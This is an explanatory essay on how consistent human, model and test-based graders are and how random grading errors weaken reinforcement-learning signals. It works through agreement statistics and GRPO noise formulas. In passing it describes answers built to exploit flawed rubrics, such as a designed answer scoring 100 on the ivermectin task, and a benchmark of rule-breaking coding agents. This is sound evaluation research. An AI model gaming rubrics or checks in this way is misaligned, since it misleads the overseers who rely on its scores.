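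Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all outputs pass. Suppose that two graders both pass 80 of 100 responses, never both fail one, and split 10 and 10 on the rest. Observed agreement is 0.80, but each grader passes 90%, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports a real case in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. For 84% of the trials, all three agreed on whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities, yet kappa was 0.04 because almost every trial had randomised individuals. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 1, so the data hardly constrained kappa. Model judges can produce the same pattern. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, one judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation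 but slightly negative for two types that the agents rarely committed.

Zec and colleagues recommend always using a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for their trials. AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p) for pass-or-fail verdicts, where p is the average share of passes. This estimate of chance agreement falls as passes become more common, whereas kappa's rises. In the two examples above, observed agreement is 0.80 both times, but kappa falls from 0.52 to −0.11 while AC1 rises from 0.66 to 0.76.

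Neither number is simply the correct one. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes "chance" agreement, which always comes from an assumed model of how graders would behave. It cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 changes the model and does not repair kappa. In the second example, the two graders failed 20 responses between them but never failed the same one. A developer who wants to catch rare failures would notice this problem from the negative kappa but would miss it from the AC1 of 0.76. It is safest to publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate either statistic.

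Two statistics are also hard to compare if they cover different items. Norman and colleagues found that judges who matched human choices about 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, had kappas near 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, though they attribute the gap to it. If chance agreement is one-third, as they estimate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because their percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

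Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The 100 responses in the first example received 200 verdicts, 140 passes and 60 fails. Two verdicts drawn at random from that pool differ with a probability of 0.422, and the graders actually disagreed on 0.20 of the responses, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.422 ≈ 0.53. That is almost the same as kappa, and alpha can be just as misleading when nearly everything passes. Its advantage is that it also works with, for example, five graders who each skipped some responses, and it can weight disagreements by their size. With squared differences, a 7 against a 9 counts four times as much as a 7 against an 8. The choice of weights affects the result, so an alpha for scores is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were used.

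Alpha is also calculated without regard to who gave which verdict, so it cannot distinguish graders who hold different fixed standards from graders whose own verdicts keep changing. Having each grader regrade the same items can reveal the difference. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), for example, one model judge agreed almost perfectly with itself over three runs, but alpha between that judge and a second one was only 0.63, so rerunning the first judge would have done almost nothing to reduce their disagreement.

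### Comparing scores on a scale

For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In the simplest version, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out, each score is the sum of an overall mean, an amount that belongs to the output, and a random error. Then

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + error variance)

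If the variance between outputs is 1.5 and the error variance is 1.0, the ICC is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. This is the reliability of a single grading.

Other versions of the ICC allow for some graders being consistently harsher than others. Suppose one teacher gives four essays 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of ten, and a second gives the same essays 6, 7, 9 and 10. The second teacher's scores are always two points higher, but both teachers rank the essays identically. The "consistency" ICC ignores the constant gap and equals 1, while the "absolute agreement" ICC counts it as error. The variance between essays is 3.33 and the variance between the teachers' averages is 2, so the absolute agreement ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 2), or 0.625. Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute agreement ICC is a sign of systematic differences between graders.

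Which version matters for training depends on whether the same teacher scores every response to a prompt. If so, GRPO removes the teacher's leniency by subtracting the group mean. If different teachers score the responses, one can gain two points just by being assigned to the lenient teacher, so the developer needs the absolute version.

An ICC, like any measure of reliability, depends partly on how much the outputs differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how large this effect can be for a related coefficient, KR-20, which treats the items on a checklist as many small gradings of the same response. Zhu constructed short science answers containing known claims, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was certain. KR-20 was 0.52 both for a model judge that made some mistakes and for the perfectly correct verdicts. In simulations with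 the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how widely the responses varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

This makes a fixed threshold for reliability hard to defend. Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as evidence that a model lacks the basic capability to be a judge. Zhu objects that the same judge could score above or below 0.7 depending on the samples, and the simulations support this. A developer choosing between two judges can still compare their ICCs on the same outputs, because the variety of the material is then the same for both.

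### What repetition buys

Averaging several gradings reduces random error. If one grading has a reliability of ρ, the reliability of the mean of k gradings is

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It follows from the definition of reliability, because averaging k independent gradings divides the error variance by k and leaves the differences between outputs alone. When reliability is 0.60, real differences supply 0.6 of the variance and error supplies 0.4. Averaging four gradings shrinks the error to 0.1, so reliability rises to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The gains soon diminish:

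| Gradings averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.96 |

The formula also applies to human graders. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports ICCs of about 0.5 for single human ratings. Averaging three such ratings would raise the ICC to about 0.75.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Suppose each grading has an error rate e of 15% and the errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two gradings are wrong or if all three are:

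3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.057 + 0.003 ≈ 0.06

Three gradings therefore cut the error rate from 15% to about 6%, and five cut it to about 3%.

Real gradings are rarely independent. A judge that misreads an ambiguous reference answer once will probably misread it again. In the extreme case, the judge is always wrong about the same 15% of responses and always right about the others, so the error rate stays at 15% no matter how many of its gradings are combined by majority vote.

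Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe the cases in between with a correlation c. It is 0 if an error in one grading says nothing about the next grading of the same response, and 1 if the judge repeats every error. Their model gives each response its own probability of a wrong verdict, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For three gradings, the model reduces to

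majority error = e − e(1 − e)(1 − 2e) × (1 − c)² / (1 + c)

| Correlation between errors | Error rate after a vote of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% |
| 0.3 | 11.6% |
| 0.7 | 14.5% |
| 1 | 15% |

Even a modest correlation removes more than half of the benefit of repeated voting. On one benchmark, Yang and colleagues estimated correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 for repeated gradings by the same judge, so the lower rows of the table are the realistic ones. Repeated voting therefore helps less the more repeatable the judge is. *LLM Judges as Raters* remarked that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", a similar conclusion about essay scores.

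Grading more outputs does not remove a shared error either. Suppose a developer uses one judge to compare several AI systems, and the judge happens to like the writing style of one of them. Every extra question gives the judge another chance to reward that style. Anand shows that, as the number of questions grows, the reliability of the systems' scores under a single judge approaches a ceiling:

V_s / (V_s + V_sj)

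V_s is the variance from differences between systems that all judges would recognise, and V_sj is the variance from judges favouring different systems. If V_sj is half of V_s, reliability cannot exceed 0.67, however many questions the developer adds. Adding judges reduces V_sj, but it does not remove a preference that all the judges share, because that preference counts as part of V_s.

### The limit that reliability sets on validity

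Random error also limits how closely scores can follow true quality. Write each score as x = t + e, where t is the average that the grader would give the output over endless repetitions and e is random error. The error widens the spread of the scores but has no connection with true quality q, so it weakens the correlation between the two:

correlation(x, q) = correlation(t, q) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the correlation between score and quality is at most the square root of the reliability. For a reliability of 0.60, the limit is √0.60, or about 0.77. Averaging four gradings raises reliability to 0.86 and the limit to about 0.93.

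The same reasoning applies when the developer checks a judge against human experts, whose ratings also contain random error. If the judge's reliability is 0.60 and the experts' is 0.50, their scores can correlate at most √(0.60 × 0.50), or about 0.55, even if both measure the same quality. Without the random error, an observed correlation of 0.45 would be 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. This correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts'. If both tend to overrate long answers, the corrected correlation will overstate how well the judge measures quality.

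A grader's correlation with quality may fall far below the limit set by its reliability. Suppose that 40% of the variance in a judge's scores comes from quality, 20% from a bias toward long answers that is unrelated to quality, and 40% from random error. The length bias recurs in every grading, so it counts as a real difference between outputs, and the measured reliability is 0.60. The limit is therefore √0.60, or about 0.77, but the actual correlation with quality is √0.40, or about 0.63. Averaging over an unlimited number of gradings would raise the reliability to 1 but the correlation only to √(0.40 / 0.60), or about 0.82.

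A grader can have a flip rate of zero and still be wrong every time, like the judge that fails every short reply. Norman and colleagues found two judges with self-agreement of about 0.99 but a strong bias linked to the order of the responses. Swapping the order reveals this bias without an answer key, but detecting general leniency requires known answers. Zhu had known answers for the constructed science responses and found that the judge credited 10.4% of missing claims but rejected only 0.1% of present ones.

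## How consistent are the graders in use?

The first chatbots trained on preferences used scores from human labellers, who often disagreed. The people who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two responses at random. If one response in every pair was truly better, and the labellers were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each labeller chose the better one about 84% of the time.

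Other studies found both higher and lower rates than that. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had four people judge 500 pairs of responses from a small chatbot, then compared the fourth person's choice with the majority of the other three. The two matched 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Yagubyan quotes agreement of 81% for people judging MT-Bench answers and 66% for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. Researchers treat ties differently, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but even at the highest rate, people disagreed on about one comparison in five.

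Experts still disagree when they grade against written criteria. OpenAI asked doctors to judge whether responses in HealthBench, its test of medical advice, met such criteria. The doctors differed enough that GPT-4.1, acting as a grader, matched their verdicts better than the average doctor did in five of the test's seven themes.

People can also agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine annotators scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.97. The answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so many were probably plainly bad. The answers compared in preference data are usually much closer in quality.

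### Asking the same person twice

Graders can disagree with their own earlier ratings as well as with each other. Yu, Aronson and colleagues, in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but nobody told the workers. Three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition. Half of the workers marked each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

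| Type of feedback | Same person agreed with themselves | Agreement by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column assumes that a worker picks every option equally often. On that assumption, the numerical scale isn't clearly noisier than the good-or-bad button. People rarely repeat an exact number, but they usually choose one close to it.

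The session took about half an hour and the task was among the simplest robot tasks, but 74 of the 90 workers gave noticeably different average scores in the second half. Of these, 48 gave higher scores and 26 gave lower ones. The same clip could therefore get a different score if it was shown later. Fatigue, practice or a change in what the workers expected of the robot could explain the shift, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

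### Close calls and the form of the question

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format of the question affects graders' preferences. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better response in a pair or called it a tie. The ratings of two responses imply a preference, which can be compared with the annotators' choice for that pair. The table gives the share of 500 human comparisons that fell into each combination of implied preference and choice.

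| | Chose a tie | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

For human graders, the two formats agreed in 40.6% of comparisons and conflicted in 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives the human conflict rate as 58%, but its table shows that rate for GPT-3.5, which did the same task.) In most conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all comparisons, or about a third of those where both produced a winner.

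Ratings produce more ties partly because people give mostly high scores. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and many got the maximum of 7, which leaves no room to rate one good response above another. In at least some cases, the choices and ratings also seem to have come from different annotators, so part of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people.

The conflicting pairs were closer in quality than the others, and annotators split more often over them. When two responses are nearly equal, the verdict depends on which criterion the annotator puts first. The instructions left this open by asking annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and also to use their own judgement. In one pair, the annotators choosing side by side preferred a dense response and found the other dull, but those giving ratings marked the dense response down heavily for ignoring part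 of its instructions.

Whether graders rate answers or choose between them can change which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses by the same chatbot. When people compared the selected responses with a reference model's answers, the choice-trained system won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained system 39.2%. When people rated the responses instead, the rating-trained system scored very slightly higher.

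Annotators may also agree for a bad reason, such as a response's confident tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertively a model worded its responses and found that this skewed how often people marked factual errors.

### Repeated verdicts from one model judge

Yagubyan's experiment is one of the largest tests of whether a judge repeats its own verdicts, with 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs of responses. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, had a mean flip rate of 13.6%. The rate was above 20% on 28% of the questions and reached 56% on one. It could exceed 50% because the judges could also call a tie. But GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten.

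A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised average agreement to 90%, and taking the majority of 11 raised it to 95%. For the 14 stable questions, three votes were enough to reach 95%. For the other 15, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 fell short of 95%. This is because voting helps little when a judge is almost evenly split. If a judge prefers one response 54% of the time, a vote of 11 will favour that response only about 61% of the time.

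These figures probably overstate how much a typical judge varies. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten on average, and the shuffled order caused some of the flips. Both judges are small, come from one provider and are now old. They also ran at a temperature of 1, and the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% when the temperature was zero. The remaining variation probably comes from order and from small arithmetic differences between runs.

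Other judges are far more repeatable. Tiwari ran two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three times on each of the 300 answers. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, and LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average. The human annotators agreed closely with one another, so inconsistency among them can't explain the weak correlations.

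### Why narrow criteria are steadier

Judges are most consistent when they grade narrow criteria. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models using rubrics written for individual maths problems. Typical criteria are whether the solution multiplies two given equations together and whether it expands the product correctly. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, marks each criterion as met or not and identifies the step where this happens. When it graded ten solutions ten times each, its verdicts on the criteria agreed at a rate of 0.983.

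That is a flip rate of about 1% to 2%, compared with Yagubyan's 13.6%. The studies differ in judge, subject and settings as well as question type, and ten solutions contain only about 66 criteria. The size of the gap still makes sense, because a forced choice between similar responses is designed to be close.

Suppose a judge's score for a response varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.6 points out of ten, roughly what Yagubyan measured. If two responses differ by 0.3 points on average and the errors follow a bell curve, the weaker one will score higher about 36% of the time. If they differ by 3 points, this will happen about once in 5,000 gradings. Yagubyan's judges were steadier than this calculation suggests when they saw both responses together, presumably because direct comparison reveals differences that separate scores miss. But the choice between two similar responses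 is always close, whereas most responses clearly meet or fail a narrow criterion, since a solution has usually either expanded the product correctly or not.

Narrow criteria also leave the judge fewer trade-offs to make. A criterion about one step of algebra involves none, but in an overall comparison the judge must decide how much clarity counts against accuracy, and a judge that writes out its reasoning may decide this differently each time.

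*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better-controlled comparison because it kept the same judge and changed the criterion. Claude 4 Sonnet graded records of an AI agent's work five times each. Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.93 for whether the agent had wasted steps but only 0.63 for the quality of its plan. An automated search then rewrote the plan-quality prompt to reduce the variation in scores. The new prompt had a more detailed rubric and clearer rules for each score, and alpha rose to 0.81.

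The search was rewarded only for consistency, and Jia and colleagues' other results show that consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. They used a different automated method to revise the judge's prompts so that it would catch more errors in records of a coding agent. The judge for tool use then found 84.7% of the known errors, more than with either of the earlier prompts, but its alpha fell from 0.83 to 0.54. Rewriting that prompt again for consistency raised alpha only to 0.74.

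A rubric's total score can be less consistent than the verdicts on its individual criteria. If a rubric has seven criteria and repeated verdicts on each independently agree 98.3% of the time, there is an 11% chance that two gradings of the same response differ on at least one criterion. Usually only one will differ, so the total changes only slightly, whereas reversing a forced choice turns a win into a loss.

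Xie and colleagues also found that the judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 criteria. The judge's own inconsistency is much too small to explain its disagreement with them on the other 10.7%.

### Changing the prompt or the judge

Repeating the same prompt doesn't show how much the verdict depends on its wording, so Yagubyan wrote a second version with the same meaning and tested both on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. A few of these changes may be due to chance, because each majority was based on 20 votes and the votes on some questions were close to evenly split anyway.

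Order and irrelevant remarks can have much larger effects on small judges. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model, to pick the correct program from a pair. Its accuracy was 61% when the correct program came first and 44% when it came second. They then added a note describing the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant. Accuracy rose to 93% when the first program was correct and fell to 8% when the second was. Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size, did better when the correct program came second, so a developer can't measure the order effect on one judge and apply the correction to another.

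A note about formatting and trivia can make larger judges less accurate too. When a GPT-based judge compared unit tests, such a note cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

Replacing the judge usually changes the scores more than rerunning it. Even Yagubyan's two judges, successive small models from the same company, gave the same majority verdict on only 76% of questions. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 as judges on 200 outputs for each of several measures. Scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as over ten runs of one judge. Alpha between the judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, about the same as between people on similar tasks.

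Dalerci and colleagues looked at the worst disagreements and found that the judges interpreted the criterion differently. When judging whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o Mini rejected it unless the source stated the connection explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score of the three judges on 90% of outputs. Neither interpretation is obviously wrong, and a more exact definition of "faithful" would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

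Recent frontier models differ in strictness too. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. In one, the model must state the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents contain no such number, and an honest answer has to explain this. For each task, one model writes a rubric, a second writes an answer designed to score well on it, and a third grades that answer and an honest one. A final model, the verifier, checks whether the designed answer breaks a written list of what an honest answer may claim. The rubric fails if the designed answer breaks the list but scores at least as high as the honest one.

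Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the answers and the scores fixed, and changed only the verifier. 33% of the rubrics failed with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash, and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two verifiers also flagged every answer that Opus 5 flagged, which suggests that the models applied different thresholds and were not simply guessing. It is unclear which verifier was right, because all three used the same list, and an audit found that some of the supposedly honest answers used for comparison omitted items the list required.

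### Redrawing the rubric

A judge that applies a fixed rubric consistently may still give a different verdict if a model writes a new rubric from the same instructions. For the ivermectin task, one rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials of prevention existed. The designed answer exploited this confusion between no evidence and no effect and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. Another rubric might not contain the mistake.

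Qin and colleagues had models write several rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics per task, and on 27 of the tasks some of its rubrics failed and others held. With three rubrics per task, results were mixed on 7 tasks for Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Haiku 4.5. These counts don't show that Opus is the least consistent, because six attempts offer more chances to disagree than three. Sonnet and Haiku also failed so often that mixed results were less likely.

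The test slightly overstates the effect of the rubric because each new rubric also led to a new designed answer and a new grading, which vary on their own. When Qin and colleagues reran the process under identical conditions, the verdict changed on 3 of 22 tasks. The selection also favored hard tasks, since at least two of three rubric writers had already failed on each one. Verdicts on ordinary questions with clear answers should be less sensitive to the rubric.

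A newer model gave a more stable total. GPT-5.6-sol's three sets of rubrics for 20 of the tasks failed on 7, 7 and 6 of them. But the verdict changed between sets on 3 tasks, which the totals alone don't show. Stable totals may be good enough for ranking models, but training uses the verdict on each task.

### Tests that pass or fail by chance

Programs can also be inconsistent graders. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Common causes include a time limit that a busy computer occasionally misses, two processes that finish in an unpredictable order, and a connection to an outside service. Some tests depend on the date, or on files that an earlier test left behind.

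Flaky tests are common even in well-run projects. In 2016 the Google engineer John Micco reported that about 1.5% of the company's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. Coding environments for AI often take their tests from ordinary software projects, so their tests can be flaky too. The environments may also add to the problem by running many copies of a project at once on shared machines, where tests are more likely to exceed their time limits.

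Small failure rates add up because a repair usually has to pass every test. Suppose a task has 100 tests and each fails by chance once in a thousand runs. If the failures are independent, a correct repair will be rejected 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A wrong repair is much less likely to be accepted by chance, since every test that should catch it would have to pass by accident in the same run. Flaky tests therefore tend to raise the false negative rate more than the false positive rate.

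Running the reference solution many times before using a task will expose most flaky tests, because a known correct program should pass every time. Running only the agent's code is less informative, because if the result changes from run to run, either the test may be flaky or the agent's program may have a bug that makes it fail once in twenty runs. A developer who reran the test until it passed would hide such a bug.

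## What does random grading error do to training?

Suppose that flaky tests randomly reject one correct repair in ten and accept no wrong ones. Training a coding model on their results will sometimes make the model less likely to produce correct repairs. But because every correct repair is equally likely to be rejected, the errors largely cancel over many updates. The training signal is still right but weaker, and its strength depends on Youden's index, J.

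### How much of the signal survives

Call the false positive rate a and the false negative rate b. A wrong response gets a reward of 1 with probability a, so its average reward is a. A right response gets a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b. The gap between the two averages is 1 − a − b, which is J. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, put both cases into one formula:

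expected reward = a + J × true reward

The true reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then subtracts the group mean. If a share p of the group is right, the mean is a + Jp on average, which leaves

right response: (a + J) − (a + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong response: a − (a + Jp) = −Jp

A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p. The baseline has removed a, and J multiplies whatever is left.

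Take a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so that J = 0.7, and compare one right response with one wrong response to the same prompt:

| | Wrong response rejected (90%) | Wrong response accepted (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right response accepted (80%) | right one scores higher: 72% | tie: 8% |
| Right response rejected (20%) | tie: 18% | wrong one scores higher: 2% |

The right response scores higher 72% of the time, ties 26% of the time and scores lower 2% of the time. It scores higher more often than lower by 70 percentage points, which is J again. This difference equals J for any error rates a and b, because (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab = 1 − a − b.

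The derivation assumes the error rates are the same for every prompt and response. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers break this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. Such errors can affect training quite differently from errors that occur at uniform rates.

### Why weak signals need so much data

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so verifier noise doesn't make the advantages smaller. Instead, it makes them go to the wrong responses more often. A developer can't fix this by dividing every reward by J, because the normalisation cancels the rescaling.

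The average push in the right direction therefore shrinks in proportion to J, while the random scatter stays about the same size. Over n graded responses, the total push grows in proportion to nJ and the total scatter in proportion to √n, so their ratio is proportional to J√n. To keep that ratio constant as J falls, n must grow as 1/J².

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 1/J, or about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. The two figures differ because this one accounts only for the policy's average progress. Twice as many steps will move the policy equally far on average, but with more random movement along the way. To get equally far without the extra random movement, the developer can halve the size of each update and take four times as many steps.

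| J | Steps for the same average progress | Data for the same progress and scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 100 times |

These multiples are rough, partly because the division by the standard deviation has an effect of its own.

### One mistake in a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight correct responses to an easy prompt. With a perfect verifier, the policy learns nothing from this group. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the eight, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Training then pushes the policy away from a correct response as strongly as if it had been the only wrong one in the group. If the advantages weren't divided by the standard deviation, they would be −0.875 and +0.125.

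With a false negative rate of 20%, about 83% of groups of eight correct responses contain at least one that is wrongly rejected. Each of the eight is equally likely to be rejected, so the resulting updates don't favour any kind of response on average. They do add noise, and they make up a larger share of training as the policy gets more answers right.

The division also weakens the average signal. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that noise multiplies the average GRPO update by

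J × (standard deviation of the true rewards / standard deviation of the recorded rewards)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this factor is 0.70 on a prompt that the policy gets right half the time. It drops to 0.36 on a prompt that the policy gets right 95% of the time and to 0.45 on one that it gets right 5% of the time, because the true rewards on these prompts hardly vary but the recorded ones still do. Random errors therefore do the most damage on very easy and very hard prompts. If the developer leaves out the division, the factor is exactly J on every prompt.

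### Learning, drifting and unlearning

Does noise only slow training down, or can it change where training ends up? Rad and colleagues studied this with a simplified model, in which each response to a prompt is either right or wrong and p is the probability that the policy gives a right one. On average, p changes at each step in proportion to

(J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. Everything in this expression is positive except J, so the sign of J decides the direction:

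- If J is above zero, p rises towards 1, however noisy the verifier is.
- If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, and only chance moves it.
- If J is below zero, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than right ones, and p falls towards 0.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", because noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it finishes.

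The result holds if each update is small, the groups are large enough for chance variation to average out, grading errors depend only on whether the response is right, and there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy must also sometimes produce right responses, since training has none to reinforce if p starts at zero.

Even within the model, false negatives don't always slow training by a constant factor. Without them, rewards become almost identical as the policy nears perfection, so σ becomes tiny and dividing by it speeds up late learning. False negatives keep σ from shrinking. Late in training, cutting the remaining error to a hundredth therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100 with false negatives, compared with 10 without them.

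To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the unit tests and then reversed some verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight responses per prompt and no drift penalty. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

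| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model did improve when J was positive and collapse when it was negative, and its gains grew roughly in line with J. At J = 0.7, for example, it made 73% of the gain it made with perfect grading.

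The experiment doesn't establish that the noisy runs would eventually reach the same accuracy as the noise-free ones. Accuracy was still rising at every positive J when training stopped, and the noisy runs finished lower. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the runs would have ended.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the theory implies. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a pull less than a tenth as strong as with perfect grading, yet the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that its answers grew longer as they got worse and ran into the length limit. The training software gives cut-off answers a reward of zero, which would have lowered J further.

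The two settings with J = 0.3 also differ: false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say that this supports their result about the last stretch of learning, but that result implies that false negatives slow learning more. The early stages of learning explain the difference better. When most responses are wrong, a high false positive rate gives many of them undeserved rewards and raises σ, which weakens the average update. At a solution rate of 12.8%, the formula makes the average update 2.3 times as strong with false negatives only as with false positives only. In groups of eight, the same reasoning gives a ratio of about 1.25. So false positives probably did more harm here because the problems were hard for this model.

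### Flipping verdicts on purpose

Other researchers have reversed far more verdicts with less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. They reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes a and b both 0.4 and J only 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. Training with correct rewards raised it to 75.9%, so the model kept about 95% of the gain. When they reversed 50%, J was zero and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

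Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on only 30% of the questions. J is 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

The effect of random grading errors also depends on whether they hit all responses to a prompt together or each response separately. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. The experiment reversed 10% of the test results in four patterns. In one, a flip reversed every result for every response to a prompt. In the finest pattern, each result for each response had its own 10% chance of flipping. The table gives the best average reward on 90 held-out problems, graded correctly.

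| What a single flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips of a whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while flips within a single response lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern appears in both models and has a simple explanation.

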